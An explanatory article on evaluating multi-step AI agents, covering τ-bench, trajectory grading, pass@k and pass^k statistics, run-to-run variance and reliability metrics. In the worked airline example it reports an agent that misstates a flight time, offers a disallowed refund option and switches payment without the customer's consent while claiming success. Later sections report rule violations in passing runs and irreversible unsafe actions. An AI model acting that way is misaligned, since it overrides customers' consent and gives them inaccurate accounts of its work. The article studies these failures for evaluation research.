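# Evaluating AI agents over whole runs: goal completion, trajectory grading and human preference at scale

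## What an agent's run is and what can be scored in it

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The actions may be searches, computer commands, changes to a database or messages to a person. Companies use agents to write software, gather information and deal with customers, and they want to know how often an agent gets such work right. To find out, they give the agent tasks and score what happened. Scoring a program that gives one reply to one question means checking the reply. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions before it stops, so it is less obvious what to check.

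A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, carries out the model's calls, returns the results and determines when the run ends. Any score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic points out in its developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Changing the scaffold can change the score considerably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral 2 on the same 500 programming tasks in two scaffolds. It solved an average of 63.5% of them in one and 34.9% in the other.

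One attempt by one agent at one task is a run, and a run consists of steps. At each step the model receives everything written so far and generates a response, which may contain reasoning, a message or a tool call. The environment returns a result, and both go onto the end of the record. Bjarnason and colleagues write the full record, the trajectory, as

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening instructions, G_k is the model's response at step k, R_k is what the environment returns, K is the number of steps and ⊕ means "followed by". Whatever the model writes at step 3, right or wrong, is therefore part of what it reads at step 4 and at every step after that.

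### A flight change, step by step

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring attempts at them. Much of the current format for customer-service agents comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), developed at Sierra, a company that builds such agents. The agent has tools and a rulebook, and a second language model plays the customer. *T1-Bench* (2026) still uses this arrangement. τ-bench's direct successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes this change.

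The conference version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline part with 50 tasks, 13 tools, a policy document and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A retail part has 115 more tasks. Each task comes with an instruction for the simulated customer and an answer key. The agent sees the policy and the tools but not the instruction or the key, while the customer sees only the conversation and none of the agent's tool calls.

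*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), by Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the travel-technology company Amadeus, reports one airline run in detail. The agent was the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The customer, Aarav Garcia, has a business-class reservation from Atlanta to Philadelphia on 23 May and wants the cheapest economy flight on the following day.

The run begins with his request. He gives his user ID but doesn't know his reservation number, so the agent looks up his profile, misspelling the ID on the first try, and finds the reservation, for which he paid $2,787 with a gift card. The agent searches for direct flights on 24 May and finds none, then searches for flights with one stop and finds several.

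Before it changes anything, the agent has to check the request against the policy. Basic economy flights cannot be changed. Other reservations can, provided that the origin, destination and trip type stay the same, and any refund must go to a gift card or credit card. Garcia's request is allowed. The tools do not enforce every rule, so the model must do much of this checking itself. When Yao and colleagues took the policy document away from GPT-4o, its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The rules can also lead to a different action from the one the customer requested. In another of their examples, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight that she booked 21 hours earlier. The agent must refuse the change, but it may offer to cancel the booking because the policy allows any cancellation within 24 hours, and she accepts.

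Garcia's agent offers him two connecting flights for $207. The second leaves at 23:00 according to the database, but the agent tells him 5:00 PM. He accepts and asks for the refund as a travel certificate, an option the agent had wrongly offered. The agent sends a summary that repeats the 5:00 PM time and asks him to confirm, which he does. The agent then calls the tool that updates the database, with the certificate as the payment method, and gets an error because certificates can't be used to pay for changes. Without asking him, it calls the tool again with the gift card. This time the update goes through, $2,580 goes back to the gift card, and the agent tells him the change succeeded.

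### What a unit test takes for granted

Programmers usually check software with unit tests, which run one small part of a program on an input chosen in advance and compare the result with an answer the programmer wrote down. The airline's update tool is easy to test this way because it is an ordinary Python function that gives the same answer every time. A test can call it with a certificate and check for the error.

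Such tests rely on a fixed input giving a fixed output, but the same request to an agent can lead to a different conversation on every run.

The programmer also assumes that somebody knows the correct output, but whoever writes a task for an agent has to make sure it has one. Yao and colleagues worded each customer's instruction so that the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one final database. They drafted an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory, removed any ambiguity they found and repeated the process, running each retail task more than 40 times. This produces an answer key for the database but not for the conversation, which can go well in many ways.

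The last assumption is that parts that work individually will also work together. In Garcia's run, the search tool returned the right departure time and the update tool correctly rejected the certificate. Even the model's private reasoning converted 23:00 correctly, according to Cao and colleagues, but the customer still read 5:00 PM.

Agent evaluation still uses unit tests, but to check what the agent produces. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software projects, and the tests run on the resulting code, regardless of how the agent wrote it.

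### The end state, the path and the opinion

The final database is the easiest part of a run to score. τ-bench gives a run 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain every piece of text the answer key requires, such as a price the customer asked for. Otherwise the run gets 0. It makes sense to check the database first because, as Anthropic notes, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists. The database check is also fast, and it lets the agent handle the conversation in its own way.

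Garcia's run got full marks because the reservation had the right flights, cabin and payment method. The answer key did not cover the departure time in the agent's message. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a full score might be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could act without the customer's confirmation and still pass. Some newer benchmarks address this limit. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, adds a written criterion for the final response to 30 of its cases, where the database alone cannot show whether the agent succeeded.

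Scoring the path means reading the trajectory. Cao and colleagues compare what the agent read with what it told the customer, the policy with both what the agent said about it and what the agent did, and the actions it claimed with the actions it took. Garcia's run fails on the departure time, on the offer of a certificate, and on switching payment to the gift card without consent. That switch also made the database match, because the answer key expected the gift card.

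This was not an isolated case. Among airline runs that τ-bench had passed, GPT-5 flagged at least one violation in about 27% of its own runs and 78% of Mistral Large 3's. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs themselves and agreed with 94–95% of the flags, but nobody counted the violations that GPT-5 missed. The violation rate also depends on which rules are counted and how much weight each gets. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 perfect-score runs on τ²-bench broke some procedure, but one common breach was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which is less serious than telling a customer the wrong flight time.

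A language model normally plays the customer in τ-bench, so no person who took part in the run can be asked how it went. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 paid participants play the customer on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and asked them afterwards how it had gone. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and of how human the agent seemed hardly differed between passes and failures.

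Faults in the check probably explain some of this disagreement. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a university group that runs agent benchmarks, lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The survey may explain some too, because it let participants answer "no" when the agent had rightly refused a request. But a user's opinion also measures something different from the database check, and it depends on when someone asks. A real Garcia would probably have been satisfied at the end of the chat, but he would have answered differently after arriving at the airport six hours early. The survey participants were playing a role and had no real flight to take.

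A run can also fail a check despite an arguably good outcome. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the one in the answer key, though the airline might disagree.

### Why the same task gives different runs

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position, it computes a probability for every candidate token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely one. Yao and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1.

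Temperature 0 does not make runs identical, because the servers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result, and the order can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one is chosen, and every later step then builds on different text. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the programming tasks in the worst of its ten passes through the benchmark and 25.2% in the best.

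The environment can also change, as when a real airline sells seats while the agent is talking. τ-bench prevents this by starting every run of a task from the same database and fixing the time in its airline tasks at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately vary the environment by making tools time out or return malformed answers, reordering database fields and changing date formats. They also measure consistency of outcome separately from consistency of path, which a success rate does not distinguish, because an agent may succeed on every run and take a different path each time.

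The simulated customer works from the same instruction on every run but words it differently, so the agent faces a new conversation each time. Yao and colleagues read a sample of 50 failed airline runs for each of four ways of prompting the simulated customer, and attributed at most 4% of the failures to the customer. This suggests that the simulated customer rarely causes a failure, but it doesn't show whether the customer behaves like a person.

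Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with their human participants on a 100-point index of likeness to real users. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of participants measured against one another scored 92.7. About 29% of the human messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's messages. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers early and complained less when the agent made mistakes. By τ-bench's own check, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. With four models trained specifically to imitate users, the agent succeeded less often than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

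## Why unit tests fail for long random runs: the arithmetic

A programmer needs to run a unit test on an ordinary function only once. An agent has only some probability of getting each step right, so a long run can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. An evaluator can learn little about the run's probability of success from a single pass or fail.

### Compounding and repair

Suppose an agent has to take n steps, each step is correct with probability p regardless of the others, and one wrong step ruins the run. The chance that the first two steps are both correct is p × p, and the chance that all n are correct is

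P(success) = p^n

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that if each step independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds drops below one half at 69 steps. At 300 steps it is about 5%, although a test of single steps would score the same agent at 99%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the formula for length, showing that success falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, raising per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% extends this length from 69 steps to 693, though the improvement would hardly show in a test of single steps. To succeed in 95% of 300-step runs, an agent would have to make no more than about one error in 5,850 steps.

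Real agents do better than this because a wrong step often does not end the run. Garcia's agent misspelled his user ID, got an error and tried again. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs. Only e(1 − r) of the steps then do lasting damage, and

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With a 2% error rate per step and no repair, a 300-step run succeeds about 0.2% of the time. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, it succeeds about 55% of the time, although it makes errors just as often. Halving the error rate without any repair would raise the success rate to only about 5%.

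The 90% repair rate is an assumption, and some models fall far below it. *ReflectPO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to recover from errors, reports a preliminary experiment on the small model Qwen3-8B. Another language model searched the runs for wrong steps and found that the agent later corrected 18.74% of them. With that repair rate and the same 2% error rate per step, a 300-step run would succeed 0.7% of the time.

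Recovery also depends on the kind of work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs overall, 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use (here, tasks in a command-line terminal). Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error the agent has overlooked. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

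The formula with r also treats repair as immediate, but an agent may work with a wrong belief for many steps before noticing it. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated by an error that the agent can still repair, and irreversibly failed. At each step in their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, repair comes before failure five times out of six, and the share of runs that avoid irreversible failure rises to about 60%.

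These numbers are made up to show the mechanism, but Wang and colleagues also had Claude read 95 real failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents repair errors, but it suggests that they often had the information they needed to do so.

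### When one error leads to another

The formula p^n also assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

where λₜ is the chance that the run fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. The simple formula is the case where λₜ is the same at every step.

The annotations Rahman and colleagues collected show strong dependence between steps. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

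If only the two software figures mattered, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. The software runs averaged 28 steps. If errors fell independently, about 25% of runs of that length would contain no error. If errors clustered as the two figures imply, about 42% would. The same total number of wrong steps would fall in fewer runs, leaving more to repair in each of them.

Some of this clustering may come from the tasks, because a hard task produces more wrong steps throughout. To test whether errors also cause further errors, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, they named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. They rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Because the task had not changed,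 this shows that errors in the history cause further errors. Models that reason before they answer largely escaped the effect, but an agent's mistakes can also change files and databases, which this experiment did not test.

Dependence between tasks can also make long runs succeed more often than p^n predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Postman, gives agents small tasks in simulated software services, first one at a time and then in chains of up to 20. Wan and colleagues calculated that 19 models would complete 41.4% of the 20-task chains if failures were independent, but the models completed 74.4%. One likely reason is that a model that copes with the early tasks in a chain tends to cope with the later ones, so failures concentrate in the same chains. The grading probably contributed too. It checks only the last task and the earlier results that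 later tasks need, so an agent can skip some of the work it would have to do if it faced each task alone. Wan and colleagues did not measure how much each reason contributed.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right succeeds in 5% of 300-step runs if its errors are independent. In the extreme case where all its errors fall in 1% of runs, it succeeds at least 99% of the time at any length. An evaluator therefore cannot work out how often whole runs succeed by testing steps separately.

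It is also difficult to infer the risk of failure at each moment from the results of whole runs. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk to explain why success falls on longer tasks. Ord later concluded that the risk declines during a task, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data from whole runs cannot distinguish a declining risk from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

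### Success once, at least once, and every time

Evaluators therefore have to run whole tasks, and run them more than once. Let pᵢ be an agent's chance of succeeding at task i in a single run. Three measures summarise these chances, each averaged over all the tasks:

- pass@1, the chance that one run succeeds, is the average of pᵢ.
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k.
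- pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is the average of pᵢ^k.

For a function that gives the same answer every time, each pᵢ is either 0 or 1, so the three measures are equal and one run is enough. For an agent, they can differ widely. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five attempted bug fixes and keep one that works. An airline cannot change a customer's booking five times and keep the best result, so it should care more about pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench.

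Nobody knows pᵢ exactly, so evaluators estimate the measures from repeated runs. Suppose they run each task m times and the agent succeeds cᵢ times on task i. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k of the runs. C(cᵢ, k) of these choices contain only successes, and C(m − cᵢ, k) contain only failures. The estimators that Bjarnason and colleagues use follow directly:

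pass@k ≈ average over tasks of 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ average over tasks of C(cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on a task, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes. The task therefore scores 22% on pass^5. It scores 100% on pass@5, because with only two failures, every set of five includes at least one success. Both estimators need at least k runs of every task, where k is the set size.

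Raising the observed success rate cᵢ/m to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because an observed rate above the true one raises the result more than an equally large shortfall lowers it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses this method after five runs of each task. For a task with a true success chance of 60%, the correct pass^5 is 8%, but this method applied to five runs gives 19% on average.

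Two imaginary agents with the same pass@1 of 60% show how much the measures can differ. The "even" agent has a 60% chance of success on each task. The "split" agent always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 20% chance of success on each of the rest.

| | Even agent | Split agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 99% | 84% |
| pass^5 | 8% | 50% |

The even agent is better for someone who can check five attempts, while the split agent is much better for someone who needs every run to work. The split agent would be better still for an operator who knew in advance which half of the tasks to give it. An agent with a pass@1 of 60% can have a pass^5 anywhere from 8% to 60%. The difference matters in practice, since the 19 models Wan and colleagues tested were within 7 points of one another on pass@5 but spread over 44 points on pass^5.

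### Two kinds of error in a benchmark score

The same per-task chances determine how much a benchmark score changes when nothing about the agent has changed. Suppose an agent attempts each of N tasks once. The result on task i is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, which has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and largest for a task it passes half the time. If runs on different tasks are independent, their variances add up. The score is the sum of the results divided by N, so

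run-to-run variance of the score = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N²

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of this. Each of the even agent's tasks contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so on 500 tasks the standard deviation is √(0.24/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and its score would usually land between 56% and 64%. Half of the split agent's tasks contribute nothing and the others contribute 0.16 each, so its standard deviation is 1.3 points. On a benchmark with only 50 tasks, like the airline part of τ-bench, the standard deviations would be 6.9 and 4.0 points.

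There is also an error that would remain even if the evaluator knew every pᵢ exactly. The benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained, and another selection might have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a very large imaginary collection and splits the variance accordingly. With m runs of each task,

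variance of the score = (variance of pᵢ between tasks)/N + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/(N × m)

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but repeating the same tasks shrinks only the right-hand term. With a single run of 500 tasks, both imaginary agents have a standard error of 2.2 points under this formula. With ten runs of each task, the even agent's standard error falls to 0.7 points, because all its uncertainty came from chance within tasks. The split agent's falls only to 1.8 points, because two thirds of its variance comes from which tasks the benchmark includes.

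A developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change damaged an agent on a fixed set of tasks needs only the run-to-run term of the formula. A company that wants to predict how the agent will handle its own customers needs both terms. It also has to judge separately whether the benchmark resembles its customers' requests, which neither term covers, because people seldom choose benchmark tasks at random.

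If an evaluator has a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to cover more tasks than to repeat each task more often. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks 40 times each. This advice applies to estimating pass@1, but estimating pass^k requires repeated runs of each task, however many tasks there are.

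Miller warns against counting ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results. For the split agent, this would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of the correct 1.8. Treating related tasks as independent also understates the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error roughly tripled after accounting for the grouping. Several bugs from one software project could have the same effect in a coding benchmark.

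Lowering the temperature is also a poor remedy for noise. Miller gives the example of a true/false test where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model would always be right or always be wrong on each question. This would remove the run-to-run noise but triple the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

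The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, expresses the division between the two sources as one number:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

This ratio is 0 for the even agent, 0.16/0.24, or 0.67, for the split agent, and 1 for an ordinary program that passes some tests and fails others. Observed success rates vary between tasks partly by chance, so evaluators estimating the ratio have to subtract that part from the variance between tasks.

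Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the ICC next to accuracy and classify values below 0.5 as poor reliability. They acknowledge that a low value can also mean that the tasks are similar in difficulty, and this can make the label quite misleading. An agent with a 99% chance on every task has an ICC of 0, yet its pass^5 is 95%. The ICC is more useful for comparing agents with the same pass@1, because it then determines how often two runs in a row succeed. If s is pass@1,

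pass^2 = s² + ICC × s(1 − s)

which gives 36% for the even agent and 52% for the split one.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose one agent scores two points higher than another. To plan a test that can tell a real difference from luck, an evaluator has to choose two error rates. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and at most a 20% chance of missing a real difference of the chosen size. On the normal (bell-shaped) curve, these rates correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.80.

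If the question is only about the tasks in the benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of complete passes that each agent needs as

R = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation of the score and Δ is the difference to detect. The factor of 2 is there because both scores are noisy. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, a two-point difference takes 9 passes per agent and a one-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference always quadruples the cost.

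If the question is about similar tasks in general, the number of tasks matters as well. Miller's formula for it is

N = 2.80² × (ω² + w_A/m_A + w_B/m_B)/δ²

Here w_A and w_B are the two agents' average within-task variances, m_A and m_B are the numbers of runs per task, and δ is the difference to detect. ω² is the variance across tasks of the gap between the agents' chances of success. Both agents attempt the same tasks, so difficulty that affects them equally cancels out, and ω² is usually smaller than it would be with separate sets of tasks.

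Miller finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 tasks when ω² = 1/9 and there is no variance within tasks. In another example, with 198 tasks and considerable variance within them, running each task ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

The two formulas can lead to different conclusions about the same result. Running 500 tasks nine times each may be enough to establish a two-point lead on those tasks. But if ω² is 1/9, 500 tasks can reliably show a lead on similar tasks in general only if that lead is at least 4.2 points, no matter how many times the agents run them.

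All these calculations assume that the score follows a normal curve, which is a poor approximation when a benchmark has few tasks. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that below a few hundred tasks, the usual methods tend to greatly understate the uncertainty. For example, the usual standard error for a pass rate s over N tasks is √(s(1 − s)/N), which is zero when an agent passes every task, even if there were only five.

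### What zero failures can rule out

A simple calculation works better when a test finds no failures at all. If an agent fails a fraction f of its runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. One clean run of each of τ-bench's 165 tasks would lower that upper limit to about 1.8%.

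A small test may be good enough for harmless failures, but ordinary benchmarks are much too small to rule out rare, serious ones. If an agent deletes a customer's records once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will miss the problem about 90% of the time, while an operator who runs the agent once for each of 10,000 customers a month will see about ten deletions. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a deletion, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

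The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. Ten clean runs of each of 500 tasks would then give a bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06%. But if only certain situations lead the agent to delete records, repeating the same 500 situations adds little, and the bound is closer to 3/500, or 0.6%. Wan and colleagues had the same problem when bounding a success rate. None of their 19 models passed any chain in a certain set, with five attempts at each chain. Treating the 95 attempts at a chain as independent would bound the success rate at about 3%. They counted models instead, which gave an upper bound of 14.6% on the chance that a model passes at least once in five attempts. Because some of the models share a developer and probably much of their training, Wan and colleagues also calculated the bound for about seven independent groups, and it rose to 34.8%.

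Finally, the bound covers only failures that would have been noticed. Rahman and colleagues checked their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions and found 65, three quarters of them irreversible. Some were in runs that the benchmark had scored as solved. A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the 65. If a test used a search that caught only 23% of unsafe actions and found none in n runs, the upper bound on their rate would be about 13/n instead of the usual 3/n.

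## Experiments that repeat the same task many times

Most published agent scores come from running each task once. Several research groups have run the same tasks five, ten or 64 times with the same agent to see how much the results change and why.

### Ten passes through one coding benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve configurations on the whole benchmark ten times. Although nothing changed between passes, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in the simpler scaffold at its recommended temperature. A developer who tested it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have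 reported a gain of 3.6 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 instead of the recommended value did not reduce the standard deviation of the score in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other, while Devstral 2's averages moved by half a point or less. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable scores may therefore test a weaker agent than the one people will use and still get scores that vary between runs.

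The ten passes also show how often an agent's result on a single task changes.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2, simpler scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five runs include both passes and failures. This share is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral 2. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of passing every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%, so its chance of passing must vary widely between tasks.

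Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found even more mixed results on a benchmark of programming sessions with a simulated user. They ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 cases. It passed the automatic checks every time on 15 cases, never on one, and only sometimes on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, partly because most of that score comes from a judge model's grades, which varied less than the checks. Podivilov and colleagues take the small spread as a sign that the benchmark is stable. That is reasonable for ranking agents that are far apart, but a programmer whose work resembles the 16 unstable cases could still get inconsistent results.

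Bjarnason and colleagues compare a failed run and a successful run of the same task to find where they diverged. The task was to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over its Paginator, which splits long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. At token 94, it continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" in one run and to "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file, whose location it had assumed. This was the right file, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the syntax, and the run failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

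Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the split at token 94. That is plausible, but one pair of runs cannot establish it, because the runs could also have diverged later for other reasons. A direct test would restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare success rates.

Detecting a two-point difference takes nine passes per agent at the median standard deviation, two at the smallest in these experiments, and 13 at the largest. An evaluator cannot know which figure applies before running several passes. The spread also depends on how good the agent is. The three models date from 2025 and averaged at most 64%. If an agent solved nearly every task on this benchmark, its scores would vary little.

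### Server resources

More passes make an average more precise, but they do not correct an error that affects every pass in the same way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the computers an agent runs on can cause such an error. Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of server errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

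The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers enforced this as a strict limit and shut down any task that exceeded it, even briefly, while the leaderboard's servers were less strict. The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Removing the limit raised the success rate by 6 points.

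Server errors explain only some of that gain. Raising the strict limit to three times the recommended resources cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change by more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further cut errors by only another 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4 points, because agents could use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. With a tight limit, the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects how models rank as well as how high they score.

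The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. In a test on 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know that both agents ran under the same conditions. Its engineers also thought scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this.

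Infrastructure can also affect which tasks are included in a score. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. Leaving out the other 23 problems, 4.6% of the benchmark, could raise a score by a few points if they are unusually hard.

### Consistent results and consistent paths

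Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested the reliability of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults and the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changed data formats.

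Drawing on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four parts and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Part | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same result, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | how much success falls after tool faults, format changes and rewording |
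| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency uses the share p̂ᵢ of an agent's runs at task i that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. GLM-5.1's results on the 32 programming cases would give it an average of 0.59. An agent that always fails would average 1, so a high average doesn't by itself show that an agent performs well.

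There are two measures of path consistency, and both compare every pair of runs at the same task. The first ignores order. It takes the proportion of each type of action in the two runs, P and Q, and calculates their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over the types of action. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the runs share no type of action. Path consistency by this measure is 1 minus the average divergence.

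The second measure takes order into account. For each pair of runs, it counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer list. The score is 1 minus the average across pairs. Suppose one run looks up the customer, searches for flights and changes the booking, while another does the first two steps in the opposite order. Both runs contain the same proportion of each action, so the first measure gives 1. The second gives 0.33, because two of the three actions must be substituted.

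Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern in real agents, which tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. This matters more to an auditor checking that an agent followed a procedure than to a customer who only wants the right flight. Outcome consistency was modest for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably improve on it. Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The models' stated confidence has come closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it has not become better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it has become worse.

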